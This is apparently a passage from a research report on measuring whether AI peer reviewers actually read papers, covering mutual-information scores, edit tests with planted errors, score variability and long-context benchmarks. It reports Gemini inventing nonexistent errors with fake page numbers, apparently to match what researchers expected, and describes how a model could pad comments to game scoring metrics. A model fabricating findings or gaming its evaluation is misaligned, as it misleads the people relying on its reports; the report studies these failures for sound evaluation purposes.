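Du and colleagues applied the measure to reviews of 20 papers about language processing. Human reviews scored 6.04, Claude 3 Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. The formula favours long reviews, but length can't explain much of this gap, since human reviews in the full collection averaged 30 sentences and the models' reviews 27. These 2024 models repeated themselves more than the human reviewers did. They were most repetitive about clarity, because they praised the writing of every paper, including three that the human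 reviewers and the senior reviewer overseeing them had agreed were hard to follow.

However, a sentence copied from the abstract gets the maximum ITF-IDF score, and so does a fabricated dropout rate. Du and colleagues report that in these reviews, 53 percent of the sentences the models wrote about a paper's strengths only rephrased the submission, and most of the others came from claims in its abstract and introduction.

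A stock remark can score well on this kind of measure if it includes a few details from the paper. "The authors should discuss the limitations in more depth" scores badly. "The authors should discuss the limitations of their 24-week trial of a tablet for knee pain in more depth" scores better because it contains several rare words and resembles fewer sentences in other reviews. But it makes the same request, and anyone could adapt it to another trial by changing the details. A model trained to raise its score could learn to add such details after reading only the abstract.

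People can recognise such padding. D'Arcy and colleagues asked their nine researchers to rate each comment on a four-point scale from very generic to very specific, and warned them that a comment can be verbose without being specific.

The researchers rated comments from three systems, all using GPT-4, without knowing which system had written each comment. One was Liang's method, and another used a one-line instruction. The third, MARG, divides the paper among several copies of GPT-4, which discuss it, draft comments, and then check and rewrite each one. The researchers rated 60 percent of the comments from the first two systems as generic, compared with 29 percent of those from MARG.

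These figures come from a small study. Liang's method produced about four comments per paper, so its 60 percent represents roughly 35 comments, and its difference from MARG could be due to chance (p = 0.08). There is stronger evidence that MARG writes more "very specific" comments, with more than three times as many as either of the others (p = 0.002).

D'Arcy and colleagues suspect that people perceive a comment as more specific when it happens to be right, which would make human ratings a weaker measure of specificity. For example, a request for more baselines (existing methods to compare with) sounds perceptive to an author who has only one, but generic to an author who already has ten. Among comments they considered accurate, the researchers still rated specific ones as good more often than generic ones (57 percent versus 19 percent).

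### Predicting a second reviewer

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, proposed GEM, an automatic estimate of mutual information meant to reward substance. They reasoned that a comment with real information about a paper should help predict what someone else will write about the same paper.

Let X be a comment and Y a second reviewer's text on the same paper. Their mutual information is:

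I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log[ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The sum covers every possible pair of texts, which nobody could list. But an average over many real pairs estimates it, so each pair needs only the logarithm. Since P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y given x), the P(x) cancels, leaving:

GEM = log P(y given x) − log P(y)

A language model can be used to calculate both terms, since the probability of the whole review is the product of the model's probabilities for the individual tokens. The software calculates this probability with and without the comment in the context, and GEM is the difference between the two logarithms. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model whose token probabilities can be inspected.

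GPT-4o rewrites both texts in a uniform style before the calculation. Otherwise, shared headings or phrases could make two reviews predictive of each other.

GEM still rewards a comment for revealing what the paper is about, which the abstract would reveal just as well. The second measure, GEM-S, therefore puts the abstract in the context both times:

GEM-S = log P(y given x and the abstract) − log P(y given the abstract)

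Suppose the second reviewer of the knee-pain report summarises the trial and then objects to the dropouts. The probabilities below are invented, and real reviews have far smaller ones.

| Comment in the context | Probability of second review | GEM | Probability with abstract | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 | | 1 in 500 | |
| Repeats the abstract | 1 in 500 | 4.6 | 1 in 500 | 0 |
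| Objects to the dropouts | 1 in 50 | 6.9 | 1 in 50 | 2.3 |

Repeating the abstract makes the second review 100 times as probable, and log(100) is 4.6. If the model already has the abstract, repeating it adds nothing, but the objection to the dropouts still makes the second review ten times as probable because the abstract doesn't mention them.

The shuffle test is a coarse version of the same calculation. In the formula for mutual information, P(x) × P(y) is the probability of getting the two texts together when each is drawn independently, as they are in shuffling. The shuffle test records only whether a comment matches. For the Nature family, a match was 72 times as common with the right paper as with a wrong one (30.85 ÷ 0.43), and for ICLR it was ten times as common. The natural logarithms of these ratios, 4.3 and 2.3, are the same kind of quantity as GEM, but for a single yes-or-no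 fact instead of a whole review.

GEM-S corresponds to a shuffle among papers that all share one abstract. Liang and colleagues came slightly closer to this than an unrestricted shuffle would, because they swapped Nature-family papers only within a journal and field.

GEM also borrows from peer prediction, which rewards people for reports that nobody can check, according to how well each person's report predicts another person's report on the same thing. This favours careful readers. Someone who has read the whole knee-pain report could ignore everything but the abstract and write the same review as someone who has read only the abstract, but the abstract-only reader could not write a review based on the full report.

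A reviewer who pads, cuts or rewords a comment without going back to the document can't add information about what the second reviewer saw. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which holds when X′ is made from X alone.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proves that a careful, truthful reviewer outscores one who didn't read the paper under review by at least the mutual information between two careful reviews, minus an allowance for errors in the language model's probabilities. When the score conditions on a synopsis such as the abstract, the margin is the information the two reviews share beyond that synopsis. The guarantee applies to averages over many papers and assumes that the other reviewer is also careful and truthful.

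### Reviews written from the abstract

Xu and colleagues tested whether these measures can detect when a reviewer has seen only the abstract. They took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and picked three human reviews of each, one to score and two to serve as second reviews. Then they replaced the scored review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o judge the reviews directly on understanding, coverage, supporting evidence and constructiveness.

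Other versions of the test used human reviews that had been either damaged or embellished without adding substance. The table shows the change in average score in standard deviations.

| Change to the human review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one written from the abstract | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Delete every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
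| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Add the same empty sentences to every review | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

The GPT-4o judge detected missing sentences very well, but it rated reviews by a model that had never received the paper above reviews by people who had been asked to read it. GEM-S rated the human reviews higher, with a gap three times as large as GEM's, so subtracting the abstract makes a large difference.

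However, the replacement changed both who wrote the reviews and how much of the paper the reviewer had seen. People wrote the originals and a model wrote the substitutes, so part of the score gain may come from the way models write. Rewording the human reviews with GPT-4o raised their scores by 0.187, about a quarter of the gain from the abstract-only reviews. The rest could come from tidier structure or from covering every heading. A cleaner experiment would compare Claude's abstract-only reviews with Claude's reviews of the full papers. Using such a judge to screen reviews is still a problem, because a fluent review by a model that hasn't read the paper may score higher than an ordinary human one.

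Robertson and Koyejo found the same weakness in GPT-4o-mini. When they asked it which of two ICLR reviews was better, without showing it the paper, it ranked the lazy and misleading reviews above the good ones by 1.69 standard deviations. When they instead asked it whether two reviews were about the same paper, the good reviews scored higher by 1.82 standard deviations.

A judge with this flaw can still agree well with people. In a graduate machine learning course, students wrote roughly 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and the instructor graded the reviews A, B or C. Xu and colleagues calculated how closely each measure's ranking followed the grades, with 1 for perfect agreement. The GPT-4o judge scored highest at 0.537, followed by GEM-S at 0.479, GEM at 0.431, and a version of GEM without the rewriting step at 0.300.

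This is probably because student reviews differ visibly in effort, for example in how much detail they give. A judge can detect those differences without checking whether the detail depends on the proposal. A researcher would have to include fluent reviews written without reading the proposal to find out whether they fool the judge.

Xu and colleagues also used GEM to rank models that had been given the papers to review. Claude 3 Opus, the best of them, beat the average human reviewer on both GEM and GEM-S. The researchers then added to the context, along with the abstract, a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that authors mention in their own papers. Opus's score fell from 11.5 to 5.9, and the human reviewers moved into first place. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models are good at retrieving what authors say about their own work, while human reviewers don't bother to repeat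 it. This fits what Du and colleagues found in the sections on strengths. The models in both studies are now old, but the method still applies. A comment gets no credit for repeating what is in the context both times, so a researcher can choose how deep into the paper a comment must go to score well.

GEM's resistance to tricks depended on which model did the rewriting. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o, adding empty sentences raised GEM by 0.138 standard deviations and GEM-S by 0.112. Abstract-only reviews still lost points, but fewer than with GPT-4o; their GEM-S score fell by 0.327.

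### Later versions and the need for a second reader

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, compares a family of these measures on seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers, including reviews from ICLR 2026. Model judges again agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate. A new measure resisted manipulation best overall.

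The new measure builds a shuffle test into every score. A model splits the second review into single claims and checks which of them the comment supports, then does the same with a review of an unrelated paper. In the simplest version, the score is the share of claims supported in the second review minus the share supported in the unrelated one. If a comment on the knee-pain report supports three of the second reviewer's eight claims and one of eight claims in a review of a crop study, its score is 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25. A stock remark tends to support claims in both reviews, so the subtraction cancels its effect.

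The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information, but every measure only estimates it. If the average estimate is always within ε of the true value, a trick that adds no information can still raise the expected score by up to 2ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, and Xu and colleagues warn that it may be large for strange, manipulated texts.

The theory does not cover some tricks. Robertson and Koyejo point out that a writer could add as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, in the hope that another writer mentions them too. GEM-S gives no credit for details from the abstract, but a reviewer can still name-drop details from the body without understanding them.

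Developers may soon have reason to care about such tricks, because the same subtraction can serve as a training signal. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) has one model predict a second model's answer with and without seeing a third model's answer, and uses the difference in log-probability to evaluate and train models.

All of these measures depend on who the second reader is. Xu and colleagues (2024) caution that if reviewers submitted only text from GPT-4o, GEM might rank GPT-4o first simply for agreeing with itself. They didn't test this, but results from Du and colleagues give the concern some support. On a scale where identical texts score 100, reviews of the same paper by different models averaged 70 to 71 for similarity, and reviews by different people averaged 59. If models wrote all the reviews being predicted, a model that missed the dropouts could score higher than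 a person who noticed them. Collections such as the ICLR 2026 reviews are more at risk of this than older ones because models can now write a whole review.

GEM-S can undervalue a careful reader's comment even when every reviewer is human. Suppose only one reviewer of the knee-pain report connects the analysis on page 9 with the dropouts on page 22. That objection doesn't help predict what the other reviewers wrote, so GEM-S scores it no higher than an irrelevant remark.

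## Tests that edit the document and look for a response

In an edit test, a researcher changes the document, asks the model to comment on both versions, and compares the comments. The test doesn't need a second reviewer, because the researcher chose the change and so knows what a careful reader should now say, even if every other reviewer would miss it.

A counterfactual edit changes something that should alter the model's comment, such as the number of patients who left a trial. For comparison, the test also needs neutral edits, which change only wording or layout. If changing the spelling changes a model's reviews as much as removing a third of the patients does, the reviews don't show that the model noticed the missing patients.

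### Calculating the response

Suppose the invented knee-pain report starts out sound, with four dropouts in the table on page 22, two from each group. For the counterfactual edit, the researcher changes the table to 80 dropouts, most from the tablet group. They also adjust every other passage that mentions how many patients finished, because otherwise the report would contradict itself, which is a different flaw and may be easier to spot. For the neutral edit, they change British spelling to American.

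The researcher then turns each comment into a number, such as its score out of ten. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average change in that number across n documents:

ATE = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(dᵢ′) − m(dᵢ)]

Here dᵢ is an original document, dᵢ′ is its edited version, and m is the number taken from the model's comment. The name comes from medical trials, with the edit in place of the drug. The researcher calculates one ATE for the counterfactual edits and another for the neutral edits, then subtracts:

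response = ATE(counterfactual) − ATE(neutral)

In this invented example, a model reviews each version of the report four times.

| Version of the report | Scores | Average | Reviews that object to the dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 dropouts | 6, 7, 6, 7 | 6.5 | 0 of 4 |
| American spelling | 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6.25 | 0 of 4 |
| 80 dropouts | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 3 of 4 |

The counterfactual edit lowers the average score by 1 point and the neutral edit lowers it by 0.25, so the response is −0.75 points. This example uses a single report, but a real study would average over many.

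The last column is more convincing than the scores, which overlap. But to fill it in, someone has to search every review for one particular objection, while a score works for any edit.

### Edits that break a paper's reasoning

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran this kind of test on automatic reviewers, which are systems that write reviews of research papers. They treat a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy in which findings, the paper's claimed contributions, rest on conclusions, and conclusions rest on results. In the knee-pain report, the finding might be that the tablet relieves knee pain, the conclusion might be that pain fell more with the tablet than with the placebo, and the results might be the pain scores in the tables. Most of these links are a good test of reading because a reader can check them using only the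 paper.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, extracted the hierarchy from each paper. It summarised the research goal, listed the paper's claims, kept those based on experiments, and ranked them by relevance to the goal. Then it linked each finding to its conclusions and each conclusion to its results, citing the passages. Three researchers checked 139 of the extracted pieces and judged 77 percent accurate.

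The same model then broke one link at a time, starting with the most important finding:

- To separate a finding from its conclusions, it turned a correlation into a cause, swapped cause and effect, or dropped the conditions on a claim.
- To separate a conclusion from its results, it added a result that the experiments didn't support. One paper reported a 5 percent gain in accuracy, and the edited version also claimed an even greater gain of 7 percent.
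- To separate a result from the conclusion above it, it weakened the result and left the conclusion standing. In one table, for instance, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

For the neutral edits, another model switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, or added small language mistakes. A fourth kind added spaces and moved tables and captions to the end.

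The final collection has 133 papers from AI conferences, with 391 damaged versions and 540 neutral ones. The three researchers examined 92 damaged versions and judged that 90 percent of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, 91 percent were plausible and 79 percent were minimal. But they often disagreed about the harm. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because of edits such as inserting the word "significant". A reviewer that passes over an edit hasn't clearly failed if researchers who saw it highlighted can't agree that it does damage.

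Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve reviewers. Nine were general models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with a short or detailed reviewing prompt, and three were purpose-built systems. For each review they recorded the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. None of the twelve responded significantly more to the damaging edits than to the neutral ones on any of these measures.

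To rank the reviewers, they divided each response by the normal variation between reviews:

z = |ATE(counterfactual) − ATE(neutral)| ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the changes that followed neutral edits, and z is averaged over the three measures. The best real reviewer, a system called Reviewer2, reached 0.126, compared with 1.702 for an artificial ideal reviewer.

### Whether the test could have found a response

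Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer to check that their measures could detect a response. They took GPT-4o-mini's review of each original paper and paraphrased it for every edited version. For the damaged versions, they also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. All three measures showed a significant response.

An ideal reviewer that always repeats the same points makes the test look more sensitive than it is. A real reviewer writes a fresh review each time and may raise quite different points, so its σ, the standard deviation across neutral edits, is much larger. Suppose two reviewers notice every flaw and take off one point for each. If neutral edits move the first reviewer's scores by a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second's by 2, their z values for the score are 2 and 0.5, even though both noticed every flaw. A fairer ideal reviewer would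 start from fresh reviews of the edited papers and add the comment about the flaw and the deduction to those.

The study is large enough that its negative result is still good evidence that these reviewers didn't respond reliably to the flaws, though they may have noticed one now and then. If the changes are independent and equally variable, the standard error of the response is √(1/391 + 1/540), or about 0.07 standard deviations. The study would usually detect a response of about 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat more after correcting for the number of reviewers tested. Suppose a reviewer's count of soundness comments has a standard deviation of 2 after neutral edits, and the reviewer adds one comment whenever it notices a flaw. Noticing half the flaws would produce a response of 0.25, which the study would probably detect, but noticing a fifth of them would produce a response of only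 0.1, which it would probably miss.

The neutral edits changed the reviews a good deal. Dycke and Gurevych set the general models to vary as little as possible and compared the statements in reviews of the original and neutrally edited versions. Depending on the reviewer, only 27 to 57 percent of the distinct statements in a pair of reviews appeared in both.

Using different models for the two kinds of edit may also bias the results. GPT-4o-mini wrote the damaging edits, while Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, wrote the neutral ones. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a model rewrite a paper can significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If rewriting a few passages also raises scores, improved style could offset the points a damaged paper loses for being less sound. Using one model for both kinds of edit would reduce this risk.

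### How much reviews vary with no edit at all

Reviews also vary when nothing in the document changes. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30 percent. But for every model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other on at least 91.5 percent of papers.

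*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found something similar with other models. Two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.81 points, depending on the model.

A one-point drop after an edit is weak evidence that the model responded to it if the researcher has only one review of each version. Suppose a model's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.7. The difference between two single reviews then has a standard deviation of about 1 point, which would hide a half-point response. With 20 reviews of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.22. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests how AI reviewers respond to rewording, first measured this variation with ten reviews of each of ten papers.

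A consistent rating can also be a poor measure of whether a model responded to an edit. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models, all released in 2026, rate submissions to ICLR 2027 from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. Planting a serious flaw in one of those 23 papers would probably leave its rating at 2, even if the model described the flaw in its written review. Guo also asked the models to estimate where each paper ranked among all submissions. On papers with known decisions, these estimates separated accepted papers from rejected ones better than the ratings did, so they may suit an edit test better.

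Changing the model version affects ratings more than rerunning the same version. When Guo replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points across 183 randomly drawn submissions. When each Opus model reviewed about two dozen papers again, only one paper per model moved into or out of that range. A researcher who reviewed the originals in February and the edited papers in September could easily mistake the effect of a model update for a response to the edits.

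### Planted errors with an answer key

A researcher can list the planted errors and count how many the model reports, rather than comparing scores. This repeats the test in the last column of the knee-pain table for many different flaws.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a change that reversed the meaning of a claim (such as "robust" to "fragile"), and an absurdity (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for the errors in 60 of the papers.

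| Papers per request | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the batches of eight, Gemini never mentioned any difficulty. It reported errors that weren't in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and gave a page number and supposed original wording for each. These invented errors resembled the planted absurdities, so Gemini seems to have inferred what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

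Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse at large batch sizes, but they acknowledge that failed downloads would produce the same pattern, since they supplied every paper as a web address and Gemini had to fetch the text itself. The results by batch size make that explanation more likely. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors (71 percent) in the batch of seven papers, but only 3 percent in the batches of eight. One more paper seems unlikely to cause that drop, unless the six batches of eight shared a conversation and their text accumulated. If the downloads did fail, this is another case of a model commenting on material it never received. Pasting the same papers directly into the request would show whether failed downloads were the cause.

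Newer models that receive the text directly do far better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. The papers appeared after the models' training had ended, so the originals weren't in the training data. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. They ranged from subtle to blatant; numerical errors, for example, ranged from a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body to percentages that add up to more than 100.

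Each damaged copy contained at most four errors, and three models from different companies judged whether a review had found them. GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors and 63.9 percent of the machine learning errors when a one-sentence prompt asked it to write a referee report. With long instructions on what to check, it found 81.1 percent of the machine learning errors. The strongest systems found more than half of even the subtle errors.

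Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got similar results with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and all eleven systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak relates this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark on which models struggled to identify deleted passages even with the original and the edited text side by side.

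A model can also catch a deletion without reading closely. The comment "The authors should say whether they registered their plans in advance" suits almost any psychology paper, but it would count as a hit if the paper's registration statement had been deleted. To find out whether the comment depends on the deletion, a researcher has to check whether the model also makes it about the intact paper.

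*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,164 edited versions of 257 AI papers, each with one passage rewritten to contradict the rest of the paper. OpenAI's o3 judged whether a review identified the contradiction. Given reviews of unedited papers, o3 correctly answered no 99.9 percent of the time, so reviews very rarely matched a contradiction by chance.

Teo and colleagues also graded the errors by importance. A model mapped each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network, and the researchers counted the links between each edited passage and the nearest main claim. Their own reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70 percent of contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. All the systems found fewer contradictions in passages further from a main claim. The scoring was generous in that a contradiction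 counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it.

### Real errors and unplanned ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of the contradictions they had planted, and in 34 percent of cases the text no longer flowed properly from one sentence to the next. A model might detect the awkward join and check that passage more closely.

They also tried their system on papers that authors had withdrawn because of a known error. It matched the stated reason in 16 percent of cases, or 26 percent when the judge accepted a similar concern. The drop may have other causes, since most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The looser standard also lets vague criticism count as a match. One author had withdrawn a paper over a flaw in Lemma 9, and the system wrote that the correctness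 of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established". A reviewer could write that about any difficult lemma without finding the flaw.

SPOT, an earlier benchmark of real errors, gave even lower figures. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT from errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged or that appeared in retraction notices. Parekh and colleagues report that it covered 83 published papers and that no model of the time found more than 21.1 percent of the errors. At most 6.1 percent of the errors any model reported matched a listed one.

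The second figure doesn't mean the other 94 percent were false. Son and colleagues warn that their answer key may be incomplete, because a paper can contain smaller errors that nobody has acknowledged, and an author's note may not cover every result an error affects. A model can also name the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason.

Lovering and colleagues had the same difficulty with planted errors. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents. According to Parekh and colleagues, the strongest model found 64 percent of them. The models also flagged many passages the experts hadn't edited, and a review found that a large majority of these were real errors in the source papers.

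Counting false alarms requires checking each complaint. Zubeldia and colleagues did this, mostly with models and software, for reviews of undamaged papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

### Why the results disagree

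In one of these studies, damaging a paper has no measurable effect on its reviews, but GPT-5.5 finds most of the damage in another. Four differences between the studies could explain this.

Models find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in conference submissions and tested two older open-weight models. Pixtral-Large caught about 70 percent of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Neither model ever caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. A reader can spot the bad p-value within one sentence, but has to compare the reversed trend with a table elsewhere. Many of Dycke and Gurevych's edits also require comparing distant passages, and some are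 mild.

Prior knowledge helps models find certain errors too. With the long checking prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58 percent of those in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better. A model that notices a famous method credited to the wrong paper has read the sentence, but it recognizes the mistake from its training.

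Dycke and Gurevych asked for ordinary reviews, whereas some other researchers told models to look for errors. Alharbi tried both with the same planted errors, and a one-sentence instruction to check raised detection from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of checking instructions:

| Percentage of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long prompt |
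|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The agent could run code and download the papers cited. On the astrophysics papers, with the short request, it just read the file and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations, but it never downloaded a cited paper. A low score on an ordinary review may therefore mean the model could have checked but didn't.

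The age of the model also makes a large difference. Dycke and Gurevych tested models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small. Zubeldia and colleagues included two small open-weight reviewers trained for this work, and neither found more than 3 percent of the errors in the same papers. Teo and colleagues reran the method of Liang and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of a GPT model, and it found considerably more contradictions. They also stopped cutting the papers short, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement. Even the models in Zubeldia's study are no longer the latest from any of the three companies.

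Finally, a review doesn't have to mention every flaw, since a reviewer might reasonably use the space for a bigger problem. Dycke and Gurevych measured average changes for this reason. Scoring against an answer key counts every omission as a miss, which favours systems that list everything. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning caught 66 errors in ten papers but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper, which is more than most conference reviewers would send an author.

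The opposite can also happen: a review mentions a flaw but barely changes otherwise. Suppose 12 of its 30 statements are positive, or 40 percent. Adding one sentence about the dropouts lowers that to 12 of 31, or 38.7 percent. Checking the review against an answer key would count this as a hit, but the drop of 1.3 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from the normal differences between reviews.

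The age of the models looks like the most important of the four explanations. GPT-5.5 found more than 60 percent of Zubeldia's errors without being told to look for them, so the prompt can't be the main reason. The kind of error can't explain everything either, because Zubeldia's general issues include some that resemble the edits by Dycke and Gurevych, such as contradictions between abstract and body and claims based on evidence that doesn't exist. GPT-5.5 found about two-thirds of these general issues with the short request. Running GPT-5.5 on the 391 damaged papers and scoring the reviews both ways would test the age explanation directly. Until someone does that, the finding of no effect is best read as a result about older reviewers.

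### What a miss shows

When a model misses a planted error, its comment doesn't depend on the error in the way a careful reader's would. There are several possible reasons, and one is that the passage never entered the model's context. Dycke and Gurevych shortened papers to the length that each model could handle well, so some edits may have been cut. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that Zubeldia and colleagues also tested, reads only the first 15 pages of a paper.

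A model can also fail to report a flaw that is in its context. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed about 17 percent of planted errors when they had all the evidence in context. They may have overlooked the relevant passages, failed to connect them, connected them and seen nothing wrong, or recognised the problem and not reported it.

Asking the model a narrower question can help tell these apart. If its review of the knee-pain report omits the dropouts, a researcher can give it only page 9 and the table on page 22, and ask whether the analysis supports the claim of success. If the model now identifies the flaw, it missed it earlier because it failed to find or connect the passages in the full report, or because of how it decided what to include. If it still sees no problem, reading the full report more carefully wouldn't have helped.

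*Tampered ML* (2026) turns this second kind of question into a benchmark. The model reads two short, closely matched experiment designs, one with a changed methodological choice, and has to pick the sounder one. Because the designs are short, a wrong answer points to a failure of judgement rather than of reading.

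## Benchmarks of reading in long documents

In long-document benchmarks, researchers give a model a long text and ask it questions with known answers. They test separately whether the model can find a passage and whether it can connect several. A model that can't find a passage when asked about it is unlikely to write comments that depend on it. Passing is less informative than failing, because a model that can find the passage may still leave it out of a comment.

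### Finding and joining facts

In the simplest test, a researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about that sentence. Greg Kamradt's 2023 version became the standard. The same year, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models struggled to use information from the middle of a long context. The middle of a research paper contains the methods and most of the tables.

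RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added harder tasks, such as following a chain of facts or gathering items scattered through the text. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, reports that many models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens or more could not perform these tasks satisfactorily at that length.

A needle is also easier to find when the question repeats its words. In 2025 researchers tested models with questions that shared almost no words with the needle. For example, if the needle was that a patient took a tablet with breakfast, the question might be who took one in the morning. All twelve models had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. They did well on texts under 1,000 tokens and much worse as the texts grew. Reviewers face this harder task, because someone looking for dropouts may have to recognise them in a table headed "Patient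 disposition".

The best models of 2026 have largely solved the needle problem. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a very long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, according to Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*. On this task, at least, the model did not overlook material in the middle of the conversation.

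Joining facts is still harder. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between coded points. In one version, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, it starts from one point and works outwards, so each step depends on the one before. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the model listed):

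F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 for finding direct links and 79.4 for following links outwards in lists of a million tokens.

| Task | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight similar requests (MRCR) | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 96.3 |
| Eight similar requests (MRCR) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
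| Working outwards (GraphWalks) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Working outwards (GraphWalks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

For MRCR, the shorter texts had 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and the longer ones had 512,000 to a million. For GraphWalks, the shorter texts had 256,000 tokens and the longer ones had a million. The two tests use different scales and different models, so only comparisons within a test mean much. In both tests, newer models' scores drop less as the text gets longer.

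Most papers are far shorter than this, and a 30-page report has only about 20,000 tokens. If a leading model ignores the body of a paper today, its length is probably not the reason. Length still matters for a book, a large codebase or a large set of contracts.

Overall rankings of models are now less informative about how well they read long documents. The independent tester Artificial Analysis included AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, in the September 2026 version of its index, used in its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, but left it out of the November version, used in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

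### Inventing facts that aren't there

Needle tests always include the answer in the text, so they can't show what a model does when the answer is missing. Roig tested 35 open-weight models on texts with and without the answer, using 172 billion tokens in all.

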